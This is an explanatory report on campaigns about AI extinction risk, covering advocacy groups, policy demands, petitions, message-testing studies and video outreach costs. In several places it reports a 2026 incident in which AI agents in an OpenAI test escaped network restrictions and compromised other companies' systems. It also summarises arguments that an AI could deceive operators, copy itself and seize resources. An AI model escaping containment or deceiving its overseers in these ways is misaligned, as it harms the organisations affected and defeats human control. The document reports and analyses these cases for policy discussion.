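# Campaigning on AI extinction risk: public communication, petitions and government comment processes, and what influences policy

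## What campaigners ask for and how the public can reach policymakers

Campaigners on AI extinction risk try to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans, usually through loss of human control over it, and that governments should act to prevent this. Nonprofit groups organise most of the campaigning, and AI researchers, former employees of AI companies and private citizens take part. Mainly specialists discussed the subject until 2023, when the success of the chatbot ChatGPT led to a much wider discussion. In March of that year, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence, making him the first prominent American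 politician to call for such a ban.

### The claim and its critics

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and several companies are openly trying to build it. Campaigners argue that nobody knows how to give such a system goals it will reliably keep, a problem researchers call alignment. A system with other goals could deceive its operators, copy itself, improve its own design and take over the resources people need to live. It could do this without hating anyone. Stop AI, a protest group, compares the danger to the way humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Those who warn of extinction differ in how sure they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls it the default outcome. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed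 in 2023, gives no probability and calls only for the risk to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Estimates of the likelihood vary widely depending on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of future AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with those from an audience at Harvard, where the median respondent chose 40–60% before the event began. People who attend such events are not typical. The wording also covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so neither group's figures are forecasts of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*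 reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI research association, declined to take part in the researchers' survey because many of its questions were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models asked the same question gave a median answer of 10%. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak independent evidence.

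Critics attack different parts of the extinction argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the best-known believers in the risk, has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* lists the incident as part of the background to a November march. LeCun blames the people who ran the agents in a badly isolated environment, and worries more that large companies will shape regulation to hinder new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing harm but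 argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* objects that once policymakers treat superintelligence as a given, a speculative assumption constrains all their other choices. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still worry seriously about AI. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction.

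### The main campaign bodies

MIRI, in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the groups. It began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, then turned to the alignment problem. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into warning the public and policymakers, because it concluded that alignment research will not succeed in time. The Future of Life Institute, active since 2014, organises open letters, advises lawmakers in several jurisdictions and runs advertising. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, mostly conducts research and trains newcomers to the field, though its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* also lists advocacy for safety standards as part of its mission.

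ControlAI focuses on legislators. It holds briefings, where campaigners explain the risk to a lawmaker or staff and ask for a specific step. It also helps people write to their representatives and works with journalists and video creators to inform the public. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign.

PauseAI and Stop AI are both protest groups, but PauseAI rejects lawbreaking, while Stop AI has made non-violent lawbreaking its method. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has chapters in many places and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. The Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder. Two former PauseAI participants started Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, said of the break, "I kicked them out" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and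 Stop AI*). Stop AI removed both founders in 2025, and five people now lead it together.

### From acknowledgement to a ban

Some of the campaigners' requests would not restrict AI developers. The mildest is only that governments state publicly that the risk exists. ControlAI puts this first in a list of policies it describes as incremental steps, and suggests official statements, parliamentary declarations and inclusion in national security assessments. Next is preparedness, meaning that named institutions monitor the risk and have response plans ready, as they do for pandemics.

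Some campaigners ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which would let development continue within limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for licensing, audits, oversight and legal liability. ControlAI wants compulsory shutdown mechanisms, with government access and regular drills. It also wants restrictions on abilities it regards as precursors to superintelligence, such as AI that develops other AI or escapes from security containment. Supporters of *Red lines*, a public call to governments, want an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things no AI developer may do.

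Some campaigners want a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that threshold. PauseAI (2025) no longer mentioned GPT-4 in its main demand, which was now a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once, but concedes that none will hold back for long while rivals continue. It therefore proposes a treaty among all members of the United Nations, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In mid-2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also asked for the option of slowing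 down, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

Calls for a ban on superintelligence differ mainly in how the ban could end. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by about 900 individuals and 313 organisations, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development can be safe and "strong public buy-in". It does not name a body to decide when either condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's own position adds a minimum of 15 years. Sanders and Stop AI want a permanent ban. Stop AI's written proposal, from about 2025, would also require destroying every existing model at or above GPT-4's level and would eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10¹² FLOP. A single modern AI chip performs that many operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the cap would outlaw almost all of today's machine learning, including medical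 and scientific tools.

MIRI has worked out a ban in the most detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty between the United States and China that other states could join. Its fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through in turn, would work roughly as follows:

- Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and submit to monitoring. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4's scale, would be illegal.
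- Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips in one cluster, about $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to move them into facilities open to inspection.
- Governments would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Against a state or company that tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military strikes.

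Even MIRI does not expect governments to adopt this without earlier steps. It proposes that the United States and China first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later agree to limits that each side can verify. MIRI responds to the objection that political will is missing by arguing that it often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or near miss. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue onto the agenda.

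### Where outsiders can enter policymaking

What a campaign asks for largely determines whom it has to reach. Only a legislature can pass a statute that bans a technology. Agencies write detailed rules, but only within the powers a legislature has given them, so a US agency without the power to prohibit superintelligence cannot do so, however many people ask. Treaties start with ministers or, in the United States, with the president and the State Department, and the Senate must then consent. In parliamentary systems, ministers also control most of the time for legislation, so in London a sympathetic minister is more useful to a campaign than a sympathetic backbencher.

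Campaigners publish polls because elected politicians watch public opinion. In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute poll found that 64% of Americans thought developers should hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The organisers of the Pro-Human declaration reported 69% for a similar question in a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters. Both polls came from organisations with a stake in the answer. More importantly, agreeing with a pollster's statement takes little effort and does not show that the issue would change anyone's vote.

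Legislators are the easiest officials for an ordinary person to approach, because they depend on voters in a particular place. Constituent contact means letters, emails, calls or visits from voters to their own representative. It can support professional briefing. ControlAI credits its list of UK supporters partly to thousands of messages from the public.

Agencies in the United States gather written views from the public in two ways. In a request for information (RFI), an agency or White House office publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer. Officials may use or summarise the answers, but they have no duty to respond or act. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the law requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments, consider them and explain the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. The agency must consider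 the arguments in the comments, but it does not have to follow the majority of commenters.

For either procedure, the agency usually keeps a docket, a public file containing the proposal or request and the comments on it. In a mass comment campaign, one group organises the submission of many identical or nearly identical comments to a docket.

People also confuse open letters with mass petitions. An open letter is a short public statement whose weight comes from who signs it, while a mass petition is a public request whose weight comes from how many people sign. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a text as a petition that was an open letter by these definitions. Its signatories were hundreds of public figures, including Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. A practical test is whether a document would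 be weakened more by losing its ten most famous names, which suggests an open letter, or nine-tenths of its signatures, which suggests a mass petition. *Ban Superintelligence*, a page on the website Change.org that anyone can sign, is a mass petition with no official standing. An official e-petition is hosted on a parliament's or government's own site, where set numbers of signatures trigger a response or a possible debate.

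### Five stages of influence

Campaigners tend to report results such as a front-page story and a new law in the same tone. A five-stage scale distinguishes between them. All the examples below are fictional.

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The press, the public or officials notice the issue | A film about runaway AI draws three million views, and a radio host asks a minister about it |
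| Endorsement | People with power or standing publicly support a particular demand | Forty members of parliament sign a call for licences for the largest AI training runs |
| Formal debate | An official body takes up the demand on the record | A parliamentary committee holds a hearing on licensing and questions three AI companies |
| Draft legal text | Someone with the authority to propose law publishes wording that contains the demand | The government introduces a bill with a clause that requires a licence |
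| Enacted rule | The wording becomes binding | Parliament passes the bill, and a regulator can fine a company that trains without a licence |

A minister who calls AI safety important has given the issue attention, but endorsement requires support for a specific proposal. Executive orders and treaties in force count as enacted rules if they bind someone. A company's voluntary promise does not, because the company can withdraw it. A measure can also skip stages, as when officials add a clause to a bill after a private meeting, before anyone has debated it.

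The scale measures how far a demand has progressed, regardless of who was responsible, so any result must be reported with the demand it refers to. A law requiring developers to report large training runs would be an enacted rule for campaigners who wanted reporting, but at most a partial step for those who wanted a ban. The same stage can also reflect very different levels of support. A US senator can introduce a bill without any colleague's support, and most bills in Congress never become law, whereas a bill from a government with a parliamentary majority usually passes.

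## Deciding whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms

Campaigners who want governments to prevent extinction can open with that risk, as ControlAI and MIRI usually do. Others open with harms people have already encountered, such as lost jobs, chatbots that befriend children, or data centres that strain local water and power supplies. Campaigners can also start with these familiar harms and work up to extinction. Communication researchers use the term "framing" for the choice of which harm, cause and remedy a message puts first. Framing affects what people ask for as well as how many respond. For example, someone who signs a petition because of a data centre's water use has not necessarily asked for limits on superintelligence.

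### Message tests with the public

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies protest movements, ran the most direct test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports the results. In the trial, dated March 2026, the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. It had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. On its mobilisation index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of all. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

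The essay describes the index only as a measure of willingness to act, and a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab expressed every result relative to the strongest message. If so, the score of 14 means that extinction messages raised willingness about a seventh as much as environmental messages did, not that 14% of readers acted. The index would be the same whether environmental messages raised willingness by 7 points and extinction messages by 1, or by 70 points and 10. A low score also does not show that extinction messages put people off, since only a comparison with people who had read nothing about AI's harms could show that.

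The petition figure combines all participants, so it cannot show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's earlier funding proposal on the site Manifund, planned eight groups and measures of both intentions and real actions. If the Lab kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. At a signing rate of 25%, two groups of that size would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The Lab also acknowledged there that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it.

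Extinction also came last in an American test that used a different method. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 people which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality, mental health and extinction did badly. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

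The technique, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. In its simplest form it gives each message the following score:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. Some theme must therefore score below zero, even if all six would move people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

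Jobs worked best as a theme in the United States but came well behind the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, and they asked respondents to predict their own behaviour, which people do poorly. Focus groups also gave reason for caution about jobs, because participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

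Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found a similar gap between opinion and action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The statement increased support for intervention by politicians by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. A follow-up survey about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. Many message tests record only what people say they would do. In this study, almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% went to the site and signed.

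Evidence beyond the Social Change Lab trial also supports the environmental frame. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But most of these groups want to stop a particular building, and a developer who loses in one town can build in another.

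FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) complicates the advice to lead with the most alarming nearby harm. It recommends that advocates move away from stories of corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This is in tension with Social Change Lab's finding that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But FrameWorks wanted to build public understanding, while the Lab wanted to know what gets people to act. The Lab's result is also a correlation, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be angry. People who were already inclined to act may have been angrier.

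An average score can also hide large differences between audiences. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* combined focus groups, a survey of 2,774 British adults and a test of five policy messages. It sorted the public into six mindsets, which, according to its abstract, predicted responses to messages better than demographics did. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly divided respondents from five countries into twenty groups and picked out two as especially promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians" already worry about climate change and other global problems, and are more open to seeing AI as another. An extinction message could do reasonably well with the second group even if it fails with the public as a whole.

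Supporters of AI can use concrete messages just as well. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy with an interest in AI adoption, included a randomised test on 2,004 UK adults. The modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service persuaded them more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society.

### Why extinction may fail to mobilise people

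Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, people made to think about dying protect themselves by holding on to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message. The researchers suspect that the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention and then triggers this defence.

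Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that starts at one and doubles every month reaches 4,096 in a year, but someone who sees it rise from one to two in the first month and expects the same increase each month will predict only 13. Many extinction scenarios depend on AI systems improving their successors faster and faster, so this bias makes the scenarios feel unrealistic.

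The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People remember and engage with information more easily when they can relate it to their own lives, a tendency psychologists call the self-reference effect. Films such as *The Terminator* give people something to picture, but they also make the danger seem like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI. They also discuss a difficult case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and helped to change public opinion. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions still remembered the Second World War. This may be right, but it weakens the argument about death, since nuclear war reminds people of dying at least as strongly as AI does. AI's lack of a precedent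 is therefore the more convincing explanation.

The self-reference argument also has problems. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. In Social Change Lab's trial, concern for others was also one of the things that moved people from worry to action. A message can therefore be about other people, as long as the audience can picture them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a different barrier in place of self-reference, arguing that stories need a victim to rescue, but extinction leaves no survivors and gives the audience nothing to do. It wrongly credits this barrier to Trippenbach and colleagues.

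People can take in the argument if they have enough time. At the Harvard book talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience was self-selected, and the survey measured beliefs rather than later actions. Still, the audience had an hour of talk and discussion, while most message tests give people something closer to a sentence in an online survey.

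### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction increased. It attributes these figures to a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI. If the figures were correct, they would suggest that the warnings had failed badly or even backfired.

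The two percentages do not form a two-year trend within Seismic's five-country survey, because Seismic carried it out only in June 2025. That date comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic. They also put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls and describe it as steady.

Differences in how pollsters group answers can produce a gap of this size. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* asked 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about AI dominating humans. Of these, 69% were somewhat, very or extremely concerned, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. Comparing the broader measure from one poll with the narrower measure from another would show a large drop in concern even if opinion had not changed.

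By contrast, polls that repeat the same question show rising concern, though they ask about AI in general. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In an international poll that GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Campaigners on either side of the argument should therefore not cite the fall from 67% to 36%.

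### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Some critics also object that extinction messages draw attention to a speculative catastrophe and away from the people AI is already hurting and the companies responsible. Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says she wants the public to see AI as something that affects their "material lives" rather than as an abstract technology. Gary Marcus and AlgorithmWatch have made related complaints about the attention doomsday scenarios receive.

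The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its nearer harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they exposed some participants to stories of AI as an existential threat. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that these participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

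This answers the objection as it applies to individual opinion, but it does not settle whether extinction takes up space in newspapers, parliamentary timetables or research budgets that would otherwise go to discrimination or fraud. Readers can take on a new worry and keep their old ones, but a committee that spends a hearing on superintelligence cannot use those hours to examine faulty benefit decisions. Critics who object to how institutions divide their time, and campaigners who reply to them, both need evidence about institutions.

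### Starting with present harms and building up to extinction

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tested a combined message in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious tested groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately.

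In the first round, the script began with present problems and then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face incident came out, and Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with a plain account of OpenAI's escaped model. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

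The final script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humans by itself. It ended with specific measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" in general. Liberals liked them too, but some doubted that companies would obey or that government could enforce the rules.

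The result is promising, but focus groups are small, and Engagious changed more than one thing between rounds. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and openly admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The incident may account for most of the improvement, but the design cannot prove it. Participants in the first round had also supported the proposed policies, which did not include a ban on superintelligence, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only those policies may therefore not need to win the argument about extinction.

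Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in October 2025 and Social Change Lab's trial dates from March 2026, both before the incident. Extinction may seem less abstract to people who have since heard about a real AI system getting out of control, but campaigners need new trials to find out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the climate movement did something similar by linking everyday problems such as traffic pollution to a long-term global threat.

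### The argument for candour

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, especially if they work in policy. He argued that listeners are more likely to take the risk seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious and sensible concern than if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. On this view, years of cautious language have helped make extinction sound like a fringe idea.

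Candour also protects a campaign's reputation. If a group privately fears extinction but talks only about jobs, its opponents can easily accuse it of hiding its motives. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* avoids this by opening with warnings of human extinction before it calls for binding rules against dangerous AI. More than 200,000 people have signed it, although this does not show how many would have signed a statement about something else.

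The strongest practical argument for leading with extinction is that a campaign's message affects the law it eventually gets. Politicians can offer stricter planning rules to voters who are angry about data centres, and retraining or a tax on robots to those who fear for their jobs, but none of these would stop a company from building a system that humans could not control. Environmental harm was the most effective frame in Social Change Lab's trial, but its natural remedies also do very little about extinction.

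Trippenbach and colleagues believe campaigners can close this gap because some responses to nearer harms would also help with catastrophic ones. These include safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could produce a law that requires all of these, which would give governments institutions and powers they could extend later. The researchers compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

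They do not claim that this will happen by itself. Public pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots or warning labels, and politicians could then say they had dealt with the problem. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more encouraging example, the campaign about children that followed the death of Molly Russell, a British girl who had seen harmful content on social media. The campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave the regulator wide powers over online platforms. The Act grew well beyond the original case, but it still deals with harm to users of online services. Extending a law from harmful posts to other online content is easier than extending one from chatbots to the training of superintelligence. The essay calls the overlap between the two its least proven claim.

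Speakers can lead with a nearer harm without hiding extinction, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. They can begin with chatbots and children, then explain a few sentences later that the same lack of control could end in human extinction. Soares's criticism applies to speakers who never mention extinction.

### Voters and lawmakers respond to different things

Nearly all the message tests used members of the public, so their results may not apply to politicians. ControlAI won over its supporters in the UK parliament with an extinction message, mostly through meetings, and even *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes that work as vital. In a meeting, a lawmaker hears the whole argument and can question it, much like the Harvard audience. The lawmakers who signed are not a random sample, and their support is an endorsement rather than a law. No trial has compared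 the two frames by randomly assigning lawmakers to them.

Politicians' beliefs also only partly determine how they act. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public ranks AI low among its concerns, and that elites and institutions largely decide policy on such issues. They conclude that campaigners must make the public care, because otherwise the technology industry will win. The same fact could support the opposite strategy, since convincing a few well-placed people may achieve more than collecting thousands of half-hearted signatures while the public pays little attention to an issue.

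The better strategy probably depends on how much opposition a measure faces. A lawmaker can easily sign a statement about extinction, but voting for a law that large companies are fighting is much harder without voters who care about the result. Battiston and colleagues suggest a reason why parties have been slow to build that support themselves. In their experiment, political messages about AI tended to move people towards moderate positions, which gives parties little chance to set themselves apart. A campaign may therefore need the extinction argument to convince lawmakers and nearer harms to persuade their constituents, so that both groups support the same law.

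### One request written in two ways

Suppose a British campaign wants a law that requires independent safety tests of the most powerful AI models before companies use them, even internally. The law would let a regulator block any model that failed. The campaign could write to its supporters in either of these ways.

A message that leads with extinction could read: "Leading scientists and the heads of the biggest AI companies have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than we are. Ask your MP to support independent safety tests of the most powerful AI models before companies use them, even internally, and a regulator that can stop any model that fails."

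A message that leads with harm to children could read: "Chatbots are becoming close companions to children, and some families believe a chatbot contributed to a child's death. Companies start selling these products before anyone outside the company has checked them. Ask your MP to support independent safety tests of the most powerful AI models before companies use them, even internally, and a regulator that can stop any model that fails."

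The evidence suggests that more members of the public would act on the version about children. Messages on that theme did well in the American test in every wording Trippenbach and colleagues tried. The British evidence is less direct, because relationship harms, which scored 38 against 14 for extinction, did not concern children specifically. We can't predict from any of these studies how many extra letters MPs would receive. The extinction version might do better among people who already follow ControlAI. Its appeal to company heads would probably work poorly with conservatives if they react as the American focus groups did.

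For a meeting with an MP, the extinction version has the better record, since lawmakers have already endorsed similar wording. It also supports the whole request, whereas the version about children gives no reason to test models that companies use only internally, because children never talk to them. A minister could accept the letter's argument about children, drop the request to test internal models, and announce tests only for consumer chatbots. The campaign would have a new law, but a dangerous model could still escape before its release.

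Adding one sentence would fix much of this: "In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their restrictions and broke into another company's systems." The example shows why internal use matters and lets the writer move naturally to loss of control, in roughly the order that worked for Engagious. A campaign with a large mailing list could test the change by sending each version to a random part of the list and counting how many people write to their MP. It would need about 2,200 people per version to reliably detect a difference between response rates of 5% and 7%.

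## Reaching a mass audience through video, books and the press

Most people will never visit an AI safety group's website, so campaigners pay to reach audiences that other people have built, or try to build their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as a change of strategy. For about a decade, rich donors from the technology industry had concentrated on elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on work meant to convince them of the danger. Groups now also fund online video for the general public.

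### Paying for an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in the same period, one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Sponsorship reaches viewers who already trust the presenter and were not looking for a video about extinction. Some of them may discount the message once they know it is sponsored.

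Other videos come from channels devoted to AI risk. Donors pay for most of these, sometimes alongside the creator's savings, and a few channels earn substantial income from advertising and sponsors. YouTube shows creators how many views and new subscribers a video brought and how long people watched, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

The main expense of press outreach is staff time. ControlAI (2026) counts 18 media pieces from its work between December 2024 and January 2026, along with 14 videos by creators with more than 20 million subscribers in total. Many subscribers never open a given video, and some of the journalists might have covered the subject without ControlAI's help, so these figures don't measure how many people its work reached. The Center for AI Safety has also tried entertainment. In autumn 2026 it ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, held a retreat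 in Los Angeles for actors and media executives, and supported Team Human, a campaign by video creators for an international slowdown.

Advertising gives a campaign the most control over where and when people see its message. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the Institute could spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) called it an $8 million advertising blitz, although the announcement gave that figure as a maximum. Advertisers can count how often an advertisement ran and how many people watched to the end. To find out whether it changed opinion, they would have to poll people before and after the campaign, both in those five states and in similar states without the advertisements.

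### What a minute of attention costs

The best-known attempt to compare AI safety videos is by Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. Manifund published it, and Manifund also funds such videos, so it has an interest in the result. Abramovitch calculated the following quantity for each channel and divided it by the channel's costs:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

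The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch generally assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. The other terms are judgements:

- Audience is 1 for a random member of the world's population and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers.
- Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, set at 1.
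- Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

Costs include a market salary for people who worked unpaid, minus any income from advertising and sponsors.

On this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video with YouTube ads or running a Super Bowl commercial would buy about eight minutes per dollar, and paying people the average world wage to watch would buy ten.

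The gap is smaller than it looks, because the figure for good channels includes the quality multipliers and these comparisons do not. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had cost $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar, four times the figure for advertising. Multiplying by Miles's audience score of 12 gives about 380, if the alignment score is 1. Most of the channel's advantage therefore comes from a judgement about who watches it. Abramovitch scored the audience highly because nearly everyone asked to name an AI safety YouTuber thought of Miles first, and a few said the videos had helped lead them to their careers, but the people asked were already interested in the subject.

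The data also contained errors. One creator replied that the analysis had understated viewing of their short videos by a factor of ten and that the correct result was 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 Abramovitch had listed. Part of this gap came from a dispute about costs, because the creator counted only four weeks of grant money, while Abramovitch's method also includes the cost of unpaid time. The creator added that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast had about one million. The creator's own most popular podcasts held viewers for 12% of their length, far below the one-third assumed in the analysis.

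Mox, a venue that works with Manifund, has already used such a figure to promote a three-month paid fellowship for twenty new video creators, saying each dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes. But Abramovitch measured the average return on past spending, mostly by established creators, and warned that further spending might return more or less.

### From spending to letters

A single video shows how much is missing between minutes and political action. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a film about *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence. It told Abramovitch that the film had cost $126,000, including staff time, and later put the total nearer $160,000. By the end of the year the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. Taking the higher cost:

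- 1.4 million hours × 60 = 84 million minutes
- 84 million minutes ÷ $160,000 = 525 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality
- 84 million minutes ÷ 8.9 million views = 9.4 minutes per view
- $160,000 ÷ 8.9 million views = 1.8 cents per view

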